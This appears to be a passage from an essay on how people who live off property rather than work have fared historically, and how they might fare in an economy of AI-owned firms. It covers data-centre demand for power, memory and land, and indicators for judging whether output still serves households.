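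Before 1914, a French family could live on government bonds and expect its grandchildren to do the same, because the franc had kept its gold value for a century. Suppose the family's bonds were worth 100,000 francs and paid 3%, or 3,000 francs a year. In 1928, after a war and years of inflation, the government fixed the franc at a fifth of its old gold value. The family still received 3,000 francs a year, but they were worth only 600 prewar francs in gold. Piketty estimates that French prices rose about a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950, so by 1950 the same payment would buy what 30 francs had bought in 1913.

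These owners had both kinds of protection. The men could vote, and the government badly needed lenders. But the government had borrowed so much that repaying everyone in full would have required taxes that other voters were unlikely to accept. Inflation also meant that politicians didn't have to propose a confiscation.

Many French families had also lent to the Russian tsar. In February 1918 the Bolsheviks cancelled all of Russia's foreign loans. Nearly eighty years later, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million in settlement, around 1% of the gold value of what French investors had lent, even ignoring interest. The investors had no vote in Russia, and the Bolsheviks didn't expect to need them again. The default made it hard for the Soviet government to borrow abroad, but it still didn't pay.

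### Florence after six centuries

The longest comparison comes from Florence, where officials recorded the occupation and wealth of about 10,000 households for a tax survey in 1427. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) works out how much people with each surname typically earned and owned in 1427, then compares this with the 2011 tax records of people in Florence with the same surnames. About 800 surnames matched, covering some 52,000 taxpayers.

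People whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than people whose surname ranked at the 10th. For wealth, the gap is 12%. To check that this was not a coincidence, Barone and Mocetti randomly reshuffled the modern surnames a million times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong.

Only a faint trace of a family's wealth advantage remains after 584 years, though it is remarkable that any does. Under the higher estimate for wealth, if one family was a thousand times richer than another in 1427, its descendants would be only about 23% richer than the other's today (1,000^0.03 ≈ 1.23).

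The method also has limits. A shared surname doesn't prove descent. More than half of the surnames from 1427 had no modern match, partly because privacy rules hid surnames with five or fewer taxpayers. Families that left Florence or died out are missing. Barone and Mocetti counted only real estate as modern wealth, and estimated its value from the income it brings in.

The study is also weak evidence about passive owners, because these families worked. People today are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors or goldsmiths if people with their surname were in the same trade in 1427. Education and connections could therefore account for much of the advantage, and neither would be worth as much in an economy that didn't need human lawyers.

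### Colleges, monasteries and pensioners

Some endowments have done much better. Merton College, Oxford, was founded in 1264 and still has income from its endowment. But we hear about Merton because it survived, so it is better to compare institutions that faced the same threat. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. In 1545 Parliament gave him power over the colleges' property too, but he left Oxford and Cambridge alone and founded a new college at each. He needed the clergy and officials that the universities trained, but thought he could do without monks.

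The colleges also had some protection from inflation. An act of 1576 made them collect a third of their rents in wheat and malt, or in money at the current price of grain. This part of their income rose with prices, unlike the interest on the Leinster family's bonds.

Retired people are by far the largest group living on other people's work today. Whether dividends or taxes pay for what they consume, current workers have to produce it. But pensioners still have political power through their votes. In the 2020 US election, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Younger workers also hope to retire one day, so they have a reason to keep the system going. Even so, Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when its foreign lenders insisted on budget savings.

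### Why rulers leave property alone

*Credit.* A ruler who robs lenders will struggle to borrow again. Charles II stopped paying his bankers in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled public finances and lenders trusted it more, and government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. In an automated economy, a government's need to borrow would protect people well if they still owned most of the capital. If AI-owned firms held nearly all of it, a government could default on people and keep borrowing from the firms, as long as the firms didn't expect it to default on them too.

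*Taxes.* A king who takes a farmer's ox this year collects less grain in tax next year. But the teachers who own shares in Marlow don't help make its batteries. If a government seized their shares and left the AI manager in place, Marlow would make as many batteries as before. The need for tax revenue therefore protects the firm much better than it protects the shareholders. Other savers might stop investing after a seizure, but this would matter less once firms could pay for new factories out of their own profits.

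Rulers have usually needed soldiers, officials and at least some public support. Japan's new rulers could risk offending most samurai because they had a conscript army. Rulers with AI soldiers and officials could risk offending nearly everyone, although in a democracy they would still need votes.

Assadi argues that AI systems would respect human property because attacking one owner frightens the others. But rulers have often limited that fear. Henry VIII sold much of the monasteries' land to other landowners, which gave them a reason to support the seizure. When the samurai lost their stipends, Japanese merchants had little reason to fear for their shops because they had never received stipends. In both cases the victims were easy to tell apart from everyone else, and AI systems could tell people apart from machines just as easily. The samurai's bonds suggest that people could partly protect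 themselves by holding the same assets as those who might otherwise take them.

### Almost nothing to pay

Christiano has a good reply to this pessimism, which is that keeping people comfortable would soon cost very little compared with the output of a fast-growing economy. Suppose people receive 50 out of an output of 100, and their income stays the same while output grows by 10% a year. They would receive 2.9% of output after 30 years and 0.4% after 50. By then, seizing their income would not be worthwhile if it risked reducing output by even half a percent.

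Some of the history supports this. Japan ended the stipends when they were a huge expense but paid off the cheaper bonds. The Crown mostly kept paying pensions to former monks, who could not force it to. Parliament protected the East India Company's dividends long after shareholders had lost control. People in this example would get none of the growth, so their share would shrink, as Millidge predicts, but they would not be poor unless the things they needed became more expensive.

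But even when letting owners keep their property would have been a small burden, they have sometimes lost it because somebody else wanted it. An 1868 treaty promised the Black Hills of Dakota to the Sioux, and the United States would have given up very little by letting them keep the land. Then prospectors found gold there. In 1877 Congress took the hills, after threatening to stop the Sioux's food rations. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

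Owners can also lose income through neglect, even when it would cost little to pay them. From 1887 the US government divided much tribal land into individual plots and held many of them in trust. It leased plots to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and was supposed to pass the rent on to the owners. The amounts were tiny compared with the federal budget, but for over a century officials kept such poor records that they couldn't say how much the government owed each owner.

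Those landowners are probably the closest match in the table to people with neither labour nor power, but even they could work. All of them were US citizens from 1924, although some states kept many of them from voting for decades afterwards. The other groups are weaker matches, because the landlords sat in Parliament, the French bondholders and today's pensioners could vote, the colleges trained officials, the Florentines had trades, and the holders of Russian bonds were powerless only in Russia. No group in the table lived in an economy that could do without human work altogether, so we can't learn from these cases how such an economy would treat its rentiers.

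The Native American landowners eventually got some of their money. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation, sued the government in 1996, and it settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. She could do this because people still ran the courts, and the courts were independent of the officials who had lost the records.

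## Do machines outbid people for energy, chips and land?

People who keep their incomes can still end up with less if the things they need become more expensive. This is most likely for things whose supply can't grow quickly, such as land, or electricity while new power stations are being built. Sellers supply these to whoever pays most. In Korinek's model of people and machines, the danger to humanity comes from this kind of scarcity.

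### Two thousand households and 100 gigawatt-hours

Suppose an island has 2,000 households and some machine firms. The households spend $35,000 a year each, or $70 million in all, and put 5% of it into power. The machine firms spend $30 million and put 40% into power. The island's power stations produce 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year and can't produce any more. Buyers therefore spend $15.5 million on 100 GWh, and the price settles at 15.5 cents a kilowatt-hour (kWh). People do 70% of the spending but get less than a quarter of the power:

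people's share of the power = 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 12) ≈ 23%

That is still about 11,300 kWh per household, slightly more than an average American home uses. The table shows what happens if the machine firms grow while the households' spending stays the same.

| Machine firms' share of all spending | Price per kWh | Power per household | Supply that would keep households at 11,300 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
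| 30% | 15.5 cents | 11,300 kWh | 100 GWh |
| 50% | 31.5 cents | 5,600 kWh | 203 GWh |
| 70% | 69 cents | 2,500 kWh | 444 GWh |
| 90% | $2.56 | 700 kWh | 1,648 GWh |

By the last row, total spending on the island has grown sevenfold. No one has taken any money from the households, but each household gets 94% less power.

Real households would pay higher prices before cutting their power use by much, leaving them less to spend on other things. If each household bought 11,300 kWh regardless of price, power would take about 12% of its budget when machine firms did half the spending. If machine firms did 90% of the spending, that much power would cost more than the household's entire budget.

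Whether households can afford to bid against machine firms for power depends largely on who owns the power stations. In the last row, machine firms pay $252 million a year for power. If the households own the stations, that comes to $126,000 each, and they can easily afford to compete. The danger is to people who own nothing the machine firms need.

New supply also limits the price rise. If anyone can build a power station that pays for itself at 16 cents a kWh, competition will eventually bring the price back to about 16 cents, however much machine firms spend. But the case in the last row would require more than 16 times as much power, and prices stay high while builders wait for turbines, permits and grid connections.

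### How much power data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than the year before, while world electricity demand grew by 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its November projection was roughly 1,000 TWh (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

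Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, and the IEA expects about 3% in 2030. The share is much higher in some places. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) puts it at 4.5% for the United States in 2024 and over 20% for Virginia, and cites a projection of 9% to 17% for the United States by 2030.

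More efficient technology hasn't reduced AI's total electricity use. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. More people use AI, and newer uses such as making videos can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

### What households pay

Up to 2024, data centres probably didn't raise American household electricity rates, and they may have lowered them. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and power stations that cost about the same however much power flows through them. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers 1,000 GWh, which works out to 10 cents per kWh. If a data centre buys another 250 GWh and adds $5 million to the cost, the average falls to 8.4 cents.

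Watten and colleagues tried to measure how data centres affect household electricity rates. They couldn't simply compare states, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. Instead they used the length of interstate highway that the US government planned in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables follow those highways and data centres follow the cables, but a plan from 1947 can't reflect today's electricity prices. They estimate that the growth of data centres from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rates by about 6%.

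That figure is probably too high. It relies on an estimate for 2015 to 2024, and their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which would imply a cut of about 3%. Their simpler comparisons within states show almost no effect. A study by Rutgers (2026) also found little effect. Household bills near new data centres rose about $0.90 a month more than bills in places that had started out similar, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rutgers found no significant effect across whole utility areas, the level at which companies set rates.

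Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Processing Power* that existing data centres have raised US wholesale electricity prices, which suppliers pay, by 2% to 6%, and that proposed ones could add 20% to 50% by 2028. Their model includes power stations that companies have already announced, but not others that high prices might lead them to build. It covers only the cost of generating power, so it doesn't contradict the finding that sharing the cost of the grid among more buyers lowers bills.

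The worst effects so far are in PJM, the grid that serves Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks, and suppliers pass these capacity charges on to customers. Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent watchdog, attributes $29.4 billion of the charges over four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 this added $11.11 to a wholesale cost of $114.50 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay $10 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Such estimates leave out any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission (Utility Dive, 2026).

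Many of those data centres don't exist yet. The watchdog found that forecasts of unbuilt data centres raised prices in one auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by only 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). If companies never build the forecast ones, households will have paid to reserve power that nobody needed.

PJM is the part of the country most like the island. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) projects that its peak demand will rise from 156 gigawatts (GW) in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030, but finds that obstacles outside the market keep new supply from arriving fast enough. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that, in a Berkeley Lab study, places where demand grew tended to see smaller rate increases, with PJM as the exception.

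How much data centres raise household electricity costs in Texas depends on what power plants companies can build, and where. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 planned data centres there that would draw 38.9 GW by 2030. The data centres would add 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs in summer, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kWh. If companies could build gas plants beside these sites, the increase would be 0.92 cents, or about $8.

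Location matters even more when nobody builds new lines or power stations. In the model, adding 5 GW of demand at Houston then leaves 34.5 GWh unmet over the season. Adding it at Childress, a small town in the north-west of the state, leaves more than 500 times as much unmet, because the lines there can't carry the power. With new lines and power stations, supply meets all the demand in both cases.

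### A phone's memory and a data centre's

Computers, phones and AI chips all need memory, and a few companies make most of it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. A factory that switches capacity to make 100 gigabytes of it therefore makes about 300 fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 25 phones with 12 gigabytes each. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

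Shoppers have already felt the effects. In December 2025 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of cheap small computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 because memory costs had risen so much. The same month Micron, one of the biggest memory makers, said it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

Micron's decision fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that firms might let supply chains for goods for people decay because other customers pay better. But people can still buy memory from other companies, and high prices give those companies a reason to build factories. The shortage would be more worrying if new factories kept opening and consumers still couldn't get any of their output.

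### Fields and wells

The supply of land near a city is fixed, and data centre companies can pay far more for it than farmers can. If a field earns $300 an acre each year, a farmer who wants a 5% return can pay up to $6,000 an acre for it. A company planning a $2 billion data centre on 100 acres could pay $1 million an acre and add only 5% to the cost of the project. A farmer who owns the field becomes rich by selling it, while a tenant farmer gets nothing from the sale and has to leave.

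Local governments can stop such sales from leading to construction. In 2023 Prince William County in Virginia approved data centres on about 2,100 acres next to the Manassas battlefield. Many landowners there wanted to sell, but neighbours sued, and in 2025 a judge threw out the approval because the county hadn't given the public proper notice.

Water can also run short locally even if data centres use little of a country's total. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. That year Google agreed to pay $28.5 million to expand the city's water system. A buyer that strains the supply can therefore also help to increase it, but only if there is more water to pump.

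Residents who can't outbid a data centre can still vote against it. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten US states on 3 November 2026. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents have complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Watten and colleagues add that some state legislators have introduced bans and many towns have halted construction.

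Higher prices and lost access call for different responses. A rebate could help a household that pays $10 more a month for electricity until new power stations open, but it wouldn't replace the field that a tenant farmer has permanently lost to a data centre.

### Has AI taken money from other investment?

Machine demand could also hurt people by diverting investment from homes, hospitals or ordinary factories. Capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA, which expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. These companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

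The economist Paul Krugman and others argue that spending on data centres is crowding out other investment. Marginal Revolution's *No, DataCenters are Not Crowding-Out Other Investments* disputes the charts behind the claim. One chart, by the investor Steven Rattner, compares $51 billion of data-centre construction with a $120 billion decline elsewhere. In the standard theory, extra borrowing raises interest rates, which discourages other investment but also encourages saving. An extra $51 billion of investment should therefore displace less than $51 billion of other investment, so something else must explain most of the decline.

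Krugman's chart shows investment as a share of GDP, and that share can fall when GDP grows even if nobody invests less. According to the blog, technology investment rose by about 46% after inflation between the second quarters of 2023 and 2026, and other investment rose by about 3%.

Interest rates also don't fit the crowding-out story well. The real rate on ten-year US government debt rose by about 2.5 percentage points between late 2021 and late 2022, mostly before the AI boom, and by less than 0.7 points over the periods in the two charts. The blog suggests that tariffs, uncertainty and fading subsidies weakened other investment, while AI kept total investment up. It acknowledges that other investment might have grown faster without AI, and these charts can't rule that out.

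This is a good reply to the claim that AI companies have left other borrowers short of money, but it doesn't settle whether they have taken scarce equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and Watten and colleagues report that the backlog is pushing up prices. A town that wants a turbine for its own power station has to join the same queue, even if it can borrow cheaply.

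Some of those orders will pay for new supply. The IEA expects data centres to have roughly 15 to 27 GW of their own gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States, and 20 to 25 GW of batteries that could also help the wider grid. One data-centre operator has signed up for a battery project that will store four times as much energy as the previous record. But a data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so building one lengthens the queue for turbines.

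### When would the bidders stop working for people?

Today's data centres mostly serve people. They stream films, process payments and answer questions, and people own most of the companies behind them through shares. The IEA notes that big AI providers reported that their active users tripled over the past year. When a data centre raises a nurse's electricity bill, most of the benefit goes to other people, though the nurse may share in it by using the AI or through a pension fund that owns part of the company. The higher bill shows how machine demand can make life more expensive, but it isn't evidence that the economy has started to decouple from human needs.

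The clearest sign of a change would be data centres earning most of their revenue from AI-owned firms that sold only to one another, like Marlow in its last stage. People would then be competing for electricity with firms whose success did not benefit them.

A fall in household electricity use could also be a warning, although it can have good causes, such as better insulation or rooftop solar panels. If homes got colder and darker for years while power stations produced more each year, machine firms would be taking the new supply as well as the old. PJM's customers are not in that position. They are paying more, but nobody has shown that new power stations would fail to lower their bills.

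Governments can still put homes first in a shortage. A Texas law from 2025 lets the state's grid operator cut off large new users, including data centres, in an emergency so that homes keep their power. A government that relied on those data centres to run its own offices and defences might not dare to cut them off.

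## How can we measure what output does for people?

If an economy began to serve people less, household electricity use might fall while GDP kept rising. GDP could keep rising because it includes all investment, even in machines that two factories build only for each other.

Suppose a country's population stays the same while its output rises from 100 to 400 and household consumption rises from 68 to 80. If we leave out government and trade, investment rises from 32 to 320. People's share of output falls from 68% to 20%, yet they consume 18% more. We need both figures, because someone who saw only the share would think people had become destitute, and someone who saw only the level of consumption would miss that just 12 of the extra 300 went to people. We also need to know whether people own what the 320 paid for.

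Output is also hard to measure when products change quickly. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagine all US data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to everyone else. They estimate the island's GDP at about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. At 2023 prices, the same output comes to $31 trillion, because AI of a given quality has become so much cheaper. That is about as much as the whole US economy produces, but Americans plainly didn't become twice as well off.

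Measured growth could also be too low. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Epoch AI, a research institute, Philip Trammell argued that real GDP might grow slowly for a while even after full automation. Goods that become abundant also become cheap, so their weight in GDP falls and growth depends mostly on whatever is still scarce.

### Five measures and their blind spots

Household consumption as a share of GDP is the most direct measure of how much output people use now. It is low in any country that is investing heavily for the future, and it leaves out schools and hospitals that governments pay for. A billionaire's yacht also counts as much as the groceries of thousands of families.

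Median consumption, the amount consumed by the household in the middle, doesn't rise when only the richest household consumes more. If five households consume 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the average is 40 and the median is 30. If the richest household's consumption rises to 500, the average triples but the median stays at 30. But the median would also stay at 30 if the two poorest households consumed nothing.

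The labour share is the fraction of GDP that pays for work, so it tracks people's leverage as workers. Gijs, a blogger who uses an international dataset called the Penn World Table, puts it at 53% in the United States, down from about 65% in the 1950s. Other methods give different results, such as the stable 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Gijs puts Singapore's at only 43%, but that doesn't mean Singapore's economy serves people less well than America's. If people owned the machines, everyone could live comfortably with a labour share near zero.

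The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combine consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into one measure of welfare. They ask what fraction of American consumption would make a life in the United States as good as a life in another country, for someone who doesn't know whose life they would get. They estimate that income per person in France was about two thirds of the American level, but welfare was about nine tenths.

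Their basic method penalises inequality by using a geometric mean. If half the population consumes 40 and the other half 10, the ordinary average is 25 and the geometric mean is 20 (√(40 × 10)). If the rich half then consumes 72 and the poor half 2, the average rises to 37 but the geometric mean falls to 12. The measure is therefore good at detecting an economy that stops providing for half its people. But it treats leisure as a benefit, so a laid-off worker's unwanted free time raises the score. It also leaves out ownership, so people who lived well on payments that AI-owned firms could stop at any time would score highly until the payments stopped.

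None of these measures captures the full value of free digital services. Korinek and McKelvey point out that measures based on revenue leave out AI that companies give away. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the value of free services by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give them up. In 2017 the median American they surveyed wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year.

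People can't spend that $17,500 on rent, though. Suppose a family's rent rises by $5,000 a year, and the family gets a free AI tutor that it values at $6,000 a year. If we add the two, we would count the family as $1,000 better off, even if it can't pay the rent and has to move out.

### Following data-centre output to a household

A data centre's customers are often other firms, so we need to know what those firms do with its services. Input-output tables record what each industry sells to every other industry and to final buyers. Here is an invented economy with two industries, in billions of dollars:

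| Seller | To data centres | To other firms | To households | To investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Other firms | 40 | 0 | 320 | 40 | 400 |

Households buy $20 billion of data-centre services directly. Other firms buy $50 billion, and since 80% of what those firms sell goes to households, $40 billion of it reaches people that way. Another 10% of their sales goes back to data centres, which accounts for $5 billion of the original $100 billion, and we trace that $5 billion in the same way. Adding up all the rounds gives:

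amount reaching households = (20 + 40) ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 63

The other $37 billion ends up in investment. With hundreds of industries, a computer solves all the equations at once. Epoch AI's Daniel Carey has traced chips through real tables for another purpose. He estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks.

Input-output tables group firms by what they make, not by who owns them. Suppose human-owned haulage firms supply supermarkets, while AI-owned ones carry ore between smelters and chip plants. The table would combine them into one haulage industry with an average mix of customers, so it would not show that the AI-owned firms serve a separate chain of production.

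AI is spread across many industries, so Korinek and McKelvey want separate accounts for it. Their figures for 2025 include $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion spent on training and research. We can't use that split to measure how much AI goes to customers, because it follows from their assumption that each activity gets half of the computing power. AI companies could replace the assumption with data by reporting how they use their chips.

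### How long should we wait?

The $37 billion that went into investment may still benefit people later. A server that a company installs this year could stream films for the next five years, but the table records its whole cost as investment now. To find out whom it serves, we have to track how it is used over its working life, and how any machines it helps to build are used.

Suppose each round of machines lasts five years, and 63% of what it makes goes to households while 37% goes into new machines. If we ignore profits, 86% of the original output will have reached households after two rounds and 95% after three. If only 5% reached households in each round, half of the output would take 14 rounds, or 70 years, to reach them.

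An economy could also consume almost nothing for 20 years because its owners planned to enjoy the results afterwards. In year ten, its input-output table could be identical to that of an economy that would never benefit anyone. We therefore have to set a deadline by which output must benefit people. With a deadline of five years, we would dismiss a useful railway as pointless, and almost any project could be justified if the deadline were a century. About 20 years seems reasonable, since most of today's adults would live to see the benefits.

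Very fast growth would make the deadline harder to choose. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries it needed to copy itself, or in about two years with moderate saving. If it doubled every year, an owner who reinvested everything for ten years would have about 1,000 times as much as at the start. Many people might choose to wait for that, but if AI-owned firms were growing at the same speed, 20 years would be far too long to wait for evidence.

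### Can the machines copy themselves yet?

Trammell proposes a way to measure how close an economy is to producing things without human work. He calls it the network-adjusted capital share, meaning the fraction of a product's price that ultimately pays for capital once we have traced every input back through its suppliers:

network-adjusted share = capital's direct share + sum over inputs of (input's share of the price × input's own network-adjusted share)

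Once Marlow has no employees, it pays no wages. Suppose that $60 of the price of a $100 battery goes to Marlow's owners and $40 to suppliers, and that half of the $40 eventually pays for capital and half for human work, such as mining. The battery's network-adjusted capital share is then 80% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50). Trammell says that if a product's share were 100%, it would still get made even if everyone on Earth died. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) expect machines that could copy themselves without human work to raise growth dramatically.

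Trammell found that these shares have hardly changed. The share for semiconductors has stayed at about 50%, although data that detailed come out only every five years. He is especially interested in chips because automating their production could speed up automation everywhere else. He admits that he looked only at the United States and that some industries in Japan are more automated.

Trammell, Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy now track this measure and others in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. In July 2026 they found that the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and that the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. Of their 12 indicators of an AI-driven transformation, they rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The two rated strong are capital's share of all income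 and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were already rising before the AI boom, and the method counts a continuing trend as evidence, so the "strong" rating probably overstates the case.

The network-adjusted share can rise without automation. If a chip designer doubled its prices and kept the same engineers, more of each chip's price would go to the company's owners. The share could also reach 99% while production still depended on a few people whose wages were tiny compared with the value of the output. Even at 100%, people might own all the machines and consume everything the machines made.

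### America's boom and China's

Consumer spending makes up about two thirds of US GDP and private investment a little under a fifth, according to Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half*. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports the first official estimates for July to September 2026, all at annual rates. Consumer spending grew by 3.8%, business investment by 12.7%, and investment in information-processing equipment by 37.4%. Investment in housing, which people use directly, fell by 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centres for squeezing out home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

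The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised the estimate of overall growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, gives 5.8% for final sales to private domestic purchasers, which economists often use to judge underlying demand. That figure adds household consumption to private investment, so it wouldn't reveal that an economy had stopped serving human needs either.

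AI investment is large but still a small part of the economy. Americans invest roughly $400 billion a year in computing equipment, nearly three times as much as in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). That is a little over 1% of GDP. The five largest US technology firms can't do without paying customers for long. They risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their capital spending, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026).

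Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. Much of the equipment was imported, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP, so the 92% figure doesn't show that the economy was growing only for machines.

Statisticians also subtract too much for imports. In Epoch AI's example, a US data centre pays $50,000 for a chip in a foreign-built server. Nvidia, an American company, added $30,000 of that value by designing the chip. Statisticians subtract the full $50,000 as an import but never record Nvidia's $30,000 as an export. Epoch AI estimates that US growth has therefore been about 0.3 percentage points higher than the official figures.

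China's household consumption share fell much further without AI, from about 47% of GDP in 2000 to about 35% in 2010, roughly half the American share. Much of the rest of China's GDP went into factories, railways and flats. Households saved heavily, and from 1994 to 2007 state-owned firms paid the government no dividends, so they could reinvest their profits. Yet the economy grew so fast that household consumption roughly doubled in the decade to 2010.

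A low consumption share is therefore weak evidence that an economy has stopped serving people. But China's share had recovered only to about 40% by 2023, and some of the country's investment, such as flats that nobody lives in, has never served anyone.

### What would tell the two apart

A few indicators together could separate heavy investment for later human use from production that never returns to people:

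| What to measure | If people will benefit later | If output never returns |
|---|---|---|
| The median household's food, living space and electricity | Rise, perhaps after a short dip | Stagnate or fall while output grows |
| Household consumption as a share of GDP | Recovers within about 20 years | Keeps falling |
| Share of data-centre and chip output that reaches households, counting later use of the machines | Rises as the machines go into service | Stays low because each round mostly builds the next |
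| Share of profits that firms pay to people | Rises when owners ask for more | Stays near zero whatever owners ask for |
| Share of assets with no human beneficiary | Small and stable | Grows |

Asking for a larger payment to owners is probably the best single test, because owners can try it without waiting 20 years. If Marlow's teachers ask for a larger dividend and get it, their shares are still worth something to them. The dividend should be large enough to slow Marlow's growth, since a firm might pay small dividends just to keep its owners from complaining.

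The network-adjusted capital share isn't in the table because it could reach 100% in either case. It would show how much leverage people still had as workers if the other indicators turned bad. Edhan and Hellman add that machines that can copy themselves might still not earn enough to pay for the copies, so we should also track whether automation depends on workers' savings.

Statisticians already publish figures on consumption and dividends, but assets with no human beneficiary would be much harder to count because of the gaps in company registers that worried LoPucki.
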